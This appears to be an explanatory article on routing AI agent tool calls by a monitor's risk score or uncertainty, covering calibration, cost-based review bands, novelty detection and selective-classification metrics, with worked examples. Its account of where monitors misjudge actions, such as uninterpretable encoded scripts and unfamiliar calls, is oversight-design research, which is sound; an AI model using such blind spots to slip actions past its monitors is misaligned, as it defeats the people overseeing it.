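# Routing AI Agent Actions by a Monitor's Uncertainty or by Its Risk Score

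## What an action monitor reports and what a single score leaves out

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so its output can change things outside the conversation. At each step, the model writes a tool call, an instruction such as "run this command", "edit this file" or "send this email". A program executes the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. An action monitor is a second model that evaluates these actions. It usually returns one number, a risk score, for how likely an action is to be harmful. A rule outside the monitor uses this score to allow the action, block it, or escalate it to a more expensive checker, such as a stronger model or a person.

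A monitor can give an action a middling risk score because the evidence suggests harm but is inconclusive, or because the monitor could not work out what the action does. The score alone does not distinguish the two cases. Researchers disagree about whether it is enough for deciding how to route the action, or whether the monitor should also report which case applies.

A monitor that sees a tool call before execution can stop it, while one that sees the call afterwards can only raise an alarm, end the run or trigger a repair. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps. A late alarm is of little use when an action can't be reversed, and the report counts payments, sent messages and deleted data among such actions.

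OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a monitor of the early kind. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which networks it can reach. When an action would cross those limits, a separate model approves or denies it. According to OpenAI's documentation, this reviewer receives the exact action and a compact transcript of the session, including the user's messages and the relevant tool calls and outputs. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

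Monitors in research often judge a whole run at once. In *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), the monitor reads the user's task and a record of the agent's tool calls and their outputs, then returns a score. The run goes to a human supervisor only if the score exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers score harmless runs with the monitor and set it so that only a small fixed share of them, such as 5%, exceed it.

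### Counting a monitor's errors

Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and flags every action above its threshold. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor allows, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

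Most of the actions the monitor flags are safe, even with a false alarm rate of 1%, because safe actions are so common. Of the 1,079 flagged actions, 80 (7.4%) are harmful.

A monitor is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, one in five of the actions that a calibrated monitor scores 0.2 is harmful. In symbols, Pr(harmful | score = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*. A monitor that gave a score of 0.074 to every action it flagged and 0.0002 to every action it allowed would be calibrated on the actions above.

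Those values hold for one base rate only. If half of the actions were harmful and the same monitor kept its 20% miss rate and 1% false alarm rate, almost 99% of the flagged actions would be harmful. The monitor would separate harmful from safe actions as well as before, but a score of 0.074 for the flagged group would be far too low. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of misbehaviour by AI models, found a similar mismatch. The detector's scores fitted the pooled data well but did not match the share of positive cases within individual benchmarks.

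### What a score of 50 means

Ben-Levi and colleagues publish the instructions they give to the model that produces the final score. The score runs from 0, meaning certainty that the agent did nothing suspicious, to 100, meaning certainty that it did something unacceptable. A score of 50 means "you have no idea". The instructions then offer "the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately" as a way to understand the score.

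These two readings of 50 agree only where half of all runs are harmful. When a monitor has no information about a particular action, its best estimate of the risk is the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, it should return 0.1%, not 50%. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, which studies cheap and expensive checks of a model's answers, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out that a checker that returns the overall rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it treats all cases alike. They therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning that the scores often lie near 0 or 1.

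Bayes' rule shows how different the two readings of a score of 50 are. It multiplies the odds of harm before seeing the evidence by how many times likelier that evidence is if the action is harmful than if it is safe. At a base rate of one harmful action in 1,000, the starting odds are 1 to 999, so a monitor needs evidence 999 times likelier under harm to reach even odds. A 50 read as a probability therefore means the monitor has very strong evidence of harm, while a 50 read as "no idea" means it has no evidence either way. The scale is also coarse near zero, where nearly all actions belong. If the monitor answers in whole numbers, its lowest score above zero is 1%, which is already ten times the base rate.

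The score an uninformed monitor should return depends on which actions reach it. In the Codex snapshot, the reviewer denied 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of those it saw, because the sandbox had already filtered out most routine actions. A denial doesn't prove that an action was harmful, so these figures only suggest the order of magnitude. Test sets have a very different mix of actions. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) hand-labelled 125 coding-agent actions, mostly hard cases, and judged that 83 needed approval or blocking. A monitor with no information about an action from that set should return 66%.

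One can defend the prompt on practical grounds, because Ben-Levi and colleagues set their threshold from the scores of harmless runs. They need the scores only to rank runs correctly, so a 50 doesn't have to mean that half of such runs are harmful. But the instruction also affects the ranking. A run that the monitor cannot interpret gets 50 and ranks above a run that the monitor rates 30% likely to be harmful. That may be a sensible precaution, but it is a decision about how to treat ignorance, and the score doesn't show that it was made. A threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is would also need a real probability.

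Other scales that look similar measure different things. The judging instructions in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) define 50 out of 100 as partially harmful behaviour, so the score measures how much harm the agent did. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, scores agents' runs from 1 to 10 for severity. A number can also reflect the consequences of a decision. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) found that several models that review code reported different probabilities of failure once the prompt stated the consequences of an error.

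Survey researchers faced the problem of the ambiguous 50 long before AI agents existed. In *What can we learn from the fifties?*, Gouret (2015) examined Americans' answers about the percent chance that an investment in shares would exceed certain values a year later. The respondents had first given the lowest and highest values they thought possible, and Gouret checked whether their percentages were consistent with those limits. At least 65% of the "50 percent" answers carried no information. Another American survey dealt with this by asking people who answered 50 whether they thought a rise and a fall equally likely or were simply unsure. That question misses some uninformative answers, since 50s made up at most 70% of those Gouret identified and the rest were mostly other round numbers. Language models may behave differently from people, but the finding is a reason not to assume that only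 a score of 50 can reflect ignorance.

### Three actions with the same score

A user asks an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent proposes to delete a folder of last year's backups. The monitor can determine precisely what the command will do, but not whether the user meant to include the backups. Asking the user would resolve this. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that a label of "safe" or "unsafe" merges the question of whether an action is harmful in itself with the question of whether it is appropriate for this user. In their training data, the same action can carry different labels for different users, because one user profile requires confirmation before anything irreversible and another approves recurring routine work in advance. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* makes a similar distinction, since the reviewer may approve a high-risk action if the user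 has sufficiently authorised it.

An agent might try to run a downloaded installation script that is several hundred lines long and partly encoded. The user has plainly authorised the installation, but the monitor cannot follow the script well enough to tell whether it does anything else. That question has an answer, but finding it takes more skill or effort, and the user may be unable to provide either. A stronger model might read the script correctly, or a test run in an isolated environment might show what it does. Trębacz and colleagues report that in their evaluations more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and discerning what the user intended.

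In a third company, an agent is about to send a customer list to an analytics contractor. The firm's policy forbids sharing customer data with "outside parties" and does not mention contractors. The monitor has all the facts, but the rule has a gap that only someone with authority over the policy can fill. Turan's study gives some idea of how often judgements of risk diverge. Three simulated reviewers, each a language model with a different attitude to risk, labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan built the difference in attitude into the reviewers, so the kappa figure does not measure how much real reviewers would disagree. But when competent judges apply different standards, calibration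 is difficult because there is no single observed frequency for the score to match.

A monitor could reasonably give each of these actions a score of 50. Some judging prompts allow more than a number. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over long tasks, asks its judge to choose "unsafe action present", "no unsafe action" or "ambiguous", and to state its confidence separately from 0 to 1. "Ambiguous" is for cases with insufficient evidence, so it fits the script well but fits the customer list badly, because the evidence there is complete and the monitor instead lacks a standard for judging it.

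### The monitor's uncertainty and the agent's

Monitor uncertainty is an estimate of how likely the monitor's verdict is to be wrong. The agent can also be uncertain about whether it is doing the task correctly, and either uncertainty can be high while the other is low. For example, an agent may have good reason to expect that deleting the backups will free the space, while the monitor cannot tell whether the user would accept the deletion. An agent may also be unsure which of two spreadsheet formulas the user wants, while the monitor can be confident that either is harmless.

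Much work on escalation concerns the agent. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats every tool call as an implicit choice not to ask for guidance, and has the agent escalate when its estimated probability of being right falls below a threshold. In *LEASH*, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026) compare a weak agent's internal activations with those from its past successes and failures, and hand the task to a stronger agent when the activations resemble the failures. On a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, one such pairing completed 73.7% of tasks at 19% lower cost than the strong agent alone, which completed 72.9%. This result measures task completion, so an agent competently carrying out a harmful instruction could look like one that is doing well.

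Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives another reason not to substitute the agent's uncertainty for the monitor's when a reviewer must approve an action. According to AWS, the agent would not have proposed the action if it had judged it to be wrong. AWS recommends signals from systems independent of the agent.

### Three positions on routing

One view is that a single well-calibrated risk score is enough because it already includes the monitor's uncertainty. If one in five of the actions scored 0.2 is harmful, a "safe" verdict on those actions is wrong one time in five. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated checker, the best rule based on its score needs just two cut-offs and sends cases between them to the stronger check. Their proof compares only rules that use this one score, so it doesn't show whether a second signal would improve the decision.

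Supporters of a separate uncertainty signal argue that a system with both a risk score and an uncertainty estimate could block actions that are probably dangerous and send those the monitor is unsure about to a person or a stronger checker. Chen and colleagues partly do this with a monitor that chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. "Ask" covers actions that are acceptable in principle but whose intent or target is unclear. However, it is a recommended decision and doesn't measure how likely the monitor is to be wrong.

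On the remaining view, the monitor's uncertainty and its risk score matter only as clues to how much the next check would improve the decision. Turan proposes, as future work, escalating actions according to the expected benefit of review, within the limits of reviewers' remaining attention. Wang and colleagues take a similar approach to handovers from a weak agent to a stronger one, but use the weak agent's risk of failure as a stand-in for the benefit. The stand-in works as long as the stronger agent can do what the weaker one could not. That is plausible for the installation script, but for the customer list, a stronger model would have the same incomplete policy to read, so consulting it would not resolve the question.

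## When one probability is enough and when a second number helps

### The cost of allowing, blocking and reviewing

Suppose that allowing a harmful action carries a loss of 100, blocking a safe one a loss of 5, and a review a loss of 2, and that reviews always reach the right answer. The units are arbitrary. If an action is harmful with probability *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* for allowing it and 5(1 − *p*) for blocking it. The loss for a review is 2 whatever *p* is.

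Allowing has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 100*p* < 2, or *p* < 0.02. Blocking has a lower expected loss than reviewing when 5(1 − *p*) < 2, or *p* > 0.6. Reviewing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.6, the review band.

| *p* | Allow | Block | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 2 | Allow |
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 2 | Review |
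| 0.3 | 30 | 3.5 | 2 | Review |
| 0.7 | 70 | 1.5 | 2 | Block |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.25 | 2 | Block |

Reviews reduce expected loss the most when the probability of harm is about 0.048, where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss. With no reviewer available, that would be the cut-off between allowing and blocking. The band of probabilities sent to review is not centred on 0.5. An action 3% likely to be harmful goes to a reviewer, while one 65% likely to be harmful is blocked outright because blocking has a lower expected loss than review, even though the monitor's uncertainty is much higher for the second action.

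For a miss cost *M*, a false alarm cost *F* and a review cost *R*, the band runs from *R*/*M* to 1 − *R*/*F*. It disappears once *R* exceeds *MF*/(*M* + *F*), which is about 4.76 in the example.

This is a version of Chow's rule. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for declining to classify a pattern. In this literature, "reject" means to give no classification, not to block. In the rule's simplest form, both kinds of error have a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *c*, so the band runs from *c* to 1 − *c* and is centred on 0.5. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends the rule to unequal losses, with a separate formula for each cut-off.

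The rule requires the monitor's score to be accurate only near the cut-offs, which are 0.02 and 0.6 in the example here. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *c* is 0.2, it is enough to know that a probability is above 0.8, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Accuracy near 0.02 is hard to achieve, because a monitor that answers in whole percentages can give only one value, 0.01, between zero and that cut-off.

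*CATWAY* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to robots, uses six costs, one for each of the three choices when the action is harmful and one for each when it is not. The cost of deferring can therefore depend on whether the action is harmful, which matters if reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer missed one harmful action in ten, the upper cut-off would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. *CATWAY* also keeps the probability estimate separate from the costs, so an operator can change the costs without refitting the estimator. If a missed harmful payment cost 1,000 instead of 100, the lower cut-off for payments would fall to 0.002, and the monitor would not need to change. However, if the monitor's stated probability already reflects the consequences, as it did with some of the code-reviewing models described earlier, the rule would count them twice.

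### Two cut-offs on one calibrated score

Theorem 4.2 of Kiyani and colleagues assumes that the cheap check's score is calibrated and that the expensive check is always right. An optimal rule then uses two cut-offs. It accepts answers that score above the higher one, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the expensive check in between. The score is the probability that an answer is correct, so a high score corresponds to a low risk score.

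Their Proposition 4.3 gives the average cost of the best rule. With the costs used here, it becomes

average cost = E[min{2, 100*p*, 5(1 − *p*)}],

where E is the average over all actions. In other words, the rule picks the cheapest of the three options for each action separately. The original formula sets the cost of the expensive check to 1, so the other two costs become 50 and 2.5.

The formula also shows the value of sharp scores, meaning scores close to 0 or 1. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful. A monitor that scores every action 0.05 is calibrated, but the rule must review all 1,000 actions, at a cost of 2,000. A second monitor divides the actions into a group of 950 that includes 5 harmful ones and a group of 50 that includes 45, and scores the groups 0.005 and 0.9. It is also calibrated, apart from rounding. The rule allows the first group and blocks the second. The 5 misses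 cost 500 and the 5 false alarms cost 25, for a total of 525 with no reviews.

A calibrated score already gives the chance that a "safe" verdict is wrong. Two other common measures of uncertainty are the distance of *p* from 0.5 and the entropy,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = 0.5. For a yes-or-no label, both are calculated from *p* alone. They can't distinguish two actions with the same *p*, so they add nothing to a rule that already uses it.

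Entropy is also a poor replacement for *p*. It is 0.19 bits at both *p* = 0.03 and *p* = 0.97, but an action at 0.03 should go to review and one at 0.97 should be blocked. Escalating the highest-entropy actions first would start with those near 0.5 and reach those near 0.03 late, although missing a harmful action is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to an action that the monitor cannot interpret. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and unreadable actions are no more likely to be harmful than the rest, *p* is 0.001 and the expected loss from allowing the action is 0.1. The loss from a review is 20 times as large. Sending every "I can't tell" to a person is worthwhile only if more than 2% of unreadable actions are harmful. Encoded scripts may well exceed that rate, but a calibrated score for them would then be above 0.02, which would send them to review without a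 second number.

### When the score is wrong for some actions

Real scores are rarely calibrated, but that alone does not make a second number necessary. For choices between two options, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) find in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that someone who sees only the score does best by replacing each score with the share of positive cases observed at that score, then applying the cut-off that the costs imply. If that share never falls as the score rises, moving the cut-off works just as well. Suppose the costs put the lower edge of the review band at a 2% chance of harm, and 2% of the actions that a monitor scores 0.3 are harmful. The lower edge then belongs at a score of 0.3, and the scores don't need to be recalibrated.

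Neither repair helps when actions with the same score have different risks. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 actions a score of 0.03, and 30 of them are harmful, so the score is calibrated. But 900 of the actions are harmless, ordinary file edits, and the other 100 are encoded scripts, which include all 30 harmful actions. A rule that uses only the score must review all 1,000 actions, at a cost of 2,000. A rule that also distinguishes scripts from edits would review only the 100 scripts, at a cost of 200.

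Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this hidden variation the grouping loss and measure it as the variance of the true risks among cases with the same score. How much it matters depends on the cut-off, which is 0.048 in the running example if the only choice is between allowing and blocking. For actions scored 0.03, Perez-Lebel and colleagues' lower bound guarantees some loss once the standard deviation of the true risks exceeds about 0.023. Below that, all the true risks could still be under the cut-off, in which case knowing them would change no decision. In the scripts example, the standard deviation is 0.09.

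A monitor can be calibrated for one way of grouping actions and not for another. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines calibration with respect to a particular division of cases into groups. The weakest version puts all cases in one group, and the strongest puts each distinguishable case in its own group. A vendor's statement that a monitor is calibrated means little unless it specifies the groups used in testing.

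One remedy is to use different cut-offs for different kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. Another remedy is to combine the score with the extra information and calibrate the result. If *s* is the original score and *u* is any second signal, Pr(harmful | *s*, *u*) is still a single probability, and two cut-offs on it are enough as long as a review always costs the same and always settles the case. The best argument for a single score is therefore that the router may still need only one number, even when a second signal is valuable as an input.

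The reply depends on having labelled examples that show how *s* and *u* together relate to harm. For unfamiliar actions there may be few or none. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where a case falls in a region where the label is unclear, from novelty rejection, where it falls in a region with little or no training data. A monitor that has seen thousands of borderline file deletions may be right to score the next one 0.3. If it also gives 0.3 to a call to an industrial control system, and it has never seen that kind of call, no similar cases support the score.

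Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a classifier that meets both kinds of case. It declines to classify an input *x* when

*a* · (1 − highest class probability) + *b* · P_out(*x*)/P_in(*x*) > *c*.

The first term is the chance that the most likely label is wrong, assuming the input comes from the same source as the training data. The ratio in the second term is how many times more likely the input is under the unfamiliar source than under the training data, and *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the penalties. If *b* is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's. Otherwise, a classifier should sometimes decline even when it is almost certain of its label, because the input is too unlike its training data.

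The researchers also show that relying on confidence alone can give arbitrarily bad decisions. For example, suppose a classifier is trained on nine of ten classes and receives inputs for which those nine are always equally likely. It gives each of the nine a probability of 1/9 whether the tenth class is impossible or nearly certain. Its confidence therefore carries no information about the probability of the tenth class, which the rule needs to make a good decision.

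An unfamiliar action sent to a monitor is still either harmful or safe, unlike a photograph of an aeroplane given to a classifier of cats and dogs, which has no correct label. In principle, then, the action's risk is a single probability like any other. In practice, the training data cannot be used to estimate that probability, and Narasimhan and colleagues note that data from the unfamiliar source is rarely available either. A separate novelty signal lets the operator set a default for these actions, such as sending them all to review until there are enough labelled cases to calibrate a score.

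### When a check would settle one case and not the other

Two actions can have the same correctly estimated risk and still need different treatment. Suppose *p* is 0.3 for both. One is an encoded script, and running it in an isolated environment would show whether it is harmful. The other restarts an old server that fails to come back three times in ten, and no inspection beforehand can show whether it will fail this time.

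Without a check, blocking either action gives the lowest average loss, 3.5. Checking the script removes the doubt for a loss of only 2, so the check is worthwhile. Checking the server also adds a loss of 2, but the system still has to block the restart, for a total of 5.5. If a check has probability *q* of settling the matter, whether or not the action is harmful, it is worthwhile when 3.5*q* > 2, which means *q* must be above 0.57.

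The risk score *p* doesn't determine *q*, so a better risk score wouldn't remove the need for this second number. *q* depends on the check as well as the monitor. A low *q* should stop an escalation even when the monitor is very unsure, which is the main argument for routing by how much the next check would help. The risk score still limits that benefit. At *p* = 0.01, allowing the action costs 1 on average, so even a perfect check that costs 2 isn't worth running. A system could learn *q* from the outcomes of past checks.

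Spread in a monitor's risk estimates matters only if it indicates that a further check could find out which estimate is right, or that the mean is unreliable. Suppose one monitor evaluates an action several times and half of its estimates are 0 and half are 0.6, while another returns 0.3 every time. If the estimates are equally credible, the expected loss for both monitors is 30 if the action is allowed and 3.5 if it is blocked, because expected loss depends only on the mean.

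Nalisnick and colleagues describe a limit on how well any router can judge when to ask a person. The best rule for choosing between a model and a person is to use the person when they are more likely to be right. The person's advantage often comes from information the system doesn't have. For example, a user may know that there is a second copy of the backups. The router has no data on which users know such things, so it has to rely on how often users in similar cases turn out to be right. It will therefore sometimes skip a question that would have settled the matter or ask one that doesn't help.

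### Reducible doubt and who can reduce it

Researchers often divide uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the situation itself and cannot. By this division, the doubt about the script is epistemic and the doubt about the server restart is aleatoric. It seems natural to escalate epistemic cases and apply a default to aleatoric ones.

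Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the division between the two kinds of uncertainty is too unstable for agents that can interact with users. One of their examples is a learner that has narrowed its beliefs to two possibilities, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of possibilities still open. Estimates of the two kinds are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of a wide range of methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999, where 1 means that both put the cases in the same order.

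Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on what the system can still do. The uncertainty in an unclear request is reducible if the program can ask a question, but not if it must answer at once. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend starting with the practical task, such as deciding when to abstain, and choosing estimates that serve it. For an action monitor, that means asking what information is missing and who has it.

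When authorisation is missing, as in the backup example, the user can say whether the action is allowed, but a single measure of uncertainty can't identify this case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that an agent may report low confidence because the action is difficult or because the request is ambiguous, and that only ambiguity should lead it to ask the user. Matsnev had agents report both their confidence in the action and their uncertainty about whether the request was fully specified. In a simulated household where half of the tasks lacked necessary details, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for asking at the right time was on average 73% higher than with a method that asked for a single confidence. The method also forced a question whenever uncertainty about the request passed a threshold, so part of the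 gain may come from that rule rather than from the second number.

When the monitor lacks ability or context, the answer lies in the environment or with a more capable checker. This is the case of the encoded script. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, built a router for agents that separates this kind of doubt from doubt about what the user wants. A model proposes several interpretations of the user's goal and predicts the agent's next action under each. The method then splits the total uncertainty about the next action into two parts:

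H(average prediction) = disagreement between interpretations + average entropy within each interpretation.

Suppose a request has two equally likely interpretations. If one clearly implies deleting the backups and the other clearly implies deleting old logs, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it comes from disagreement between the interpretations, so the router asks the user. If both interpretations leave the agent evenly split between those two commands, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it lies within the interpretations, so the router looks for evidence with read-only tools. It checks for disagreement first because what to look for in the environment may depend on the user's goal.

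Li and colleagues call the disagreement aleatoric, even though asking the user reduces it, and say they use the term only to label its source. The method completed an average of 28.17% of simulated retail and airline tasks, 4.57 percentage points more than the strongest earlier method, and took fewer steps. Across the 19,022 steps they analyzed from these tasks, 89.1% of the cases concerned information held by the environment and 10.9% concerned the user. That ratio reflects customer service tasks, where a database holds most of the facts. Actions sent to a monitor because they are sensitive may raise questions of permission more often.

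When the policy itself is disputed or incomplete, neither looking it up nor asking the user works. Li and colleagues class policy constraints as facts that a tool can look up, which is reasonable when the policy gives an answer. The policy in the customer-list example gives none, and the user who asked for the transfer may have no authority to decide. The question should go to whoever owns the policy, and their answer will also settle later transfers to contractors. A calculation that counts only the current action therefore undervalues escalating to the policy owner.

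### Rules with one threshold for risk and one for uncertainty

*Agentic SABRE* (Kabuye, Issac and Neera, 2026) gives an explicit rule that uses a risk score and an uncertainty to detect ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. One neural network examines a program's file and another examines its behaviour. Each network runs 30 times with different units randomly switched off, which yields an average risk and a standard deviation. A third model combines the two averages into the risk score, and the uncertainty is the larger of the two standard deviations.

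The rule has a basic threshold and a stricter one for each number:

1. Contain the program automatically if its risk is at or above the stricter risk threshold and its uncertainty is at or below the stricter uncertainty threshold.
2. Otherwise, escalate to an analyst if the risk reaches the basic risk threshold or the uncertainty exceeds the basic uncertainty threshold.
3. Allow everything else.

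Kabuye and colleagues report up to 4.9% fewer false escalations, in relative terms, while catching the same share of ransomware. The gain is small, and the results can't show how the rule would work on two views of the same program, because the file data and the behaviour data come from collections with no malware samples in common. The researchers set the thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy minus a penalty for each escalation, rather than basing them on the consequences of individual decisions. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

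Chen and colleagues' monitor chooses between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. Its structure is similar, but it has no explicit measure of uncertainty. It gives each choice a probability, and because the three add up to 1, only two are independent. If "refuse" is the most likely, the monitor refuses. Otherwise it compares the other two, and a single threshold determines how readily it asks. An operator can raise the threshold to get more questions without changing any refusals. Small open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters rarely chose to ask, and chose execution in more than 56% of the cases that called for a question. They were not trained on the researchers' labels, so some of these errors may reflect unfamiliar definitions.

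"Risk" has another meaning in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025), which proposes a way to control agents' access to company systems. Each tool has a fixed score for how critical it is to the business. A language model writes a set of permissions for the agent's task, takes the highest score among the tools involved as the risk, and estimates its own uncertainty. In the paper's example, a person must approve the request if the risk is above 8.0 out of 10 or the uncertainty is above 0.6. Otherwise the system approves it automatically.

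This risk score measures what is at stake, not how likely harm is. In the cost rule, it plays the same role as the 100, because greater stakes lower the cut-off above which an action needs review. The design therefore combines two separate quantities. But it doesn't estimate how likely the action is to be harmful, and no experiments test it.

The grid below sets the two rules side by side. For the ransomware policy, "high" and "low" mean clearly beyond both thresholds.

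| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Ransomware: allow. Access control: approve. | Ransomware: escalate. Access control: escalate. |
| **High risk** | Ransomware: contain. Access control: escalate. | Ransomware: escalate. Access control: escalate. |

The hardest case combines high risk with high uncertainty. Fleming and colleagues illustrate it with a security agent that wants to isolate a compromised database and restore a replacement from a backup. Changing the firewall has a risk score of 9.5, and the model's uncertainty about this unusual request is 0.75. An analyst reads the plan and approves it, with permissions that expire after about ten minutes. Refusing would also have been dangerous, because the attack would have continued.

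For a score that measures the probability of harm, the cost rule gives a different answer. At *p* = 0.9, blocking costs 0.5 on average, so even a perfect review is not worth its cost of 2. Escalating makes sense if high uncertainty means that the score is unreliable. Suppose only 30% of the unfamiliar actions that a monitor scores 0.9 turn out to be harmful. Blocking them then costs 3.5 each on average, so a review is worthwhile. Blocking costs less than a review as long as more than 60% of these actions are harmful, and an operator can estimate that share by having people label a sample of actions from this cell.

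The loss from a false alarm matters just as much. Kabuye and colleagues keep uncertain cases away from automatic containment because a confident mistake could shut down legitimate software. If the loss from wrongly containing a program were 50 instead of 5, the upper cut-off would rise from 0.6 to 0.96, and a calibrated score of 0.9 would lead to review even without an uncertainty signal. False alarms can do less harm with coding agents. In the Codex snapshot, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of seven denials. If that reduced the loss from blocking a safe action to 2, and the loss from a review stayed the same, review would never be the best choice.

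Sending such a case to a reviewer also helps only if the action waits for the reviewer's answer. At *p* = 0.9, letting the action run has an expected loss of 90 if the harm happens before the reviewer responds. A monitor that checks tool calls before they run can hold them, but ransomware may already be encrypting files when an analyst opens the alert.

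## Letting a monitor abstain, and measuring the result

An ordinary error rate doesn't describe a monitor that escalates some actions, because someone else decides those actions. Evaluating it takes at least two figures: the share of actions it decides itself, and its error rate on them. Researchers call this setting selective prediction, or selective classification when the output is a label. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for what earlier work called classification with a reject option, and analysed the trade-off between deciding more cases and making fewer errors.

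Formally, a selective classifier is a pair (*f*, *g*). The classifier *f* gives a verdict *f*(*x*) on a case *x*. The selection function *g*(*x*) is 1 if that verdict stands and 0 if the system abstains. If *y* is the true label and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, then

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)].

If a monitor decides 900 of 1,000 actions and gets 18 of them wrong, its coverage is 90% and its selective risk is 2%.

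*g* usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a way to choose a threshold for deep networks that keeps selective risk below a target with high probability. They preferred risk and coverage to a cost rule because costs are often hard to state, for example when a self-driving system hands control back to the driver. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose an operating point, which are to cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or to set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. A team with a fixed number of reviewers is closer to the second situation, since its capacity limits how often the monitor can abstain.

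### A risk-coverage curve from ten verdicts

Suppose a monitor gives ten verdicts, two of which are wrong, and an evaluator sorts them from most to least confident. Keeping only the top verdict gives 10% coverage, keeping the top two gives 20%, and so on.

| Verdicts kept | Last one added | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | Right | 30% | 0 |
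| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | Right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | Right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | Right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | Right | 80% | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | Right | 100% | 2/10 = 0.200 |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average of the ten selective risks, here 0.131, and lower is better. A random order would average 0.2, the overall error rate. The best possible order puts both errors last and has an AURC of 0.031. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) proposed subtracting this best value from the AURC, which here leaves an excess AURC of 0.100.

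AURC gives great weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in first place would add 0.293 to the area, about 29 times as much as the 0.010 added by an error in last place. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this weighting is excessive. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases, including those the system abstained on. This gives the chance that any incoming case ends in an undetected error. The area under that curve for the ten verdicts is 0.09, and an error in first place counts 10 times as much as one in last place. In a comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, the new measure changed the ranking on five.

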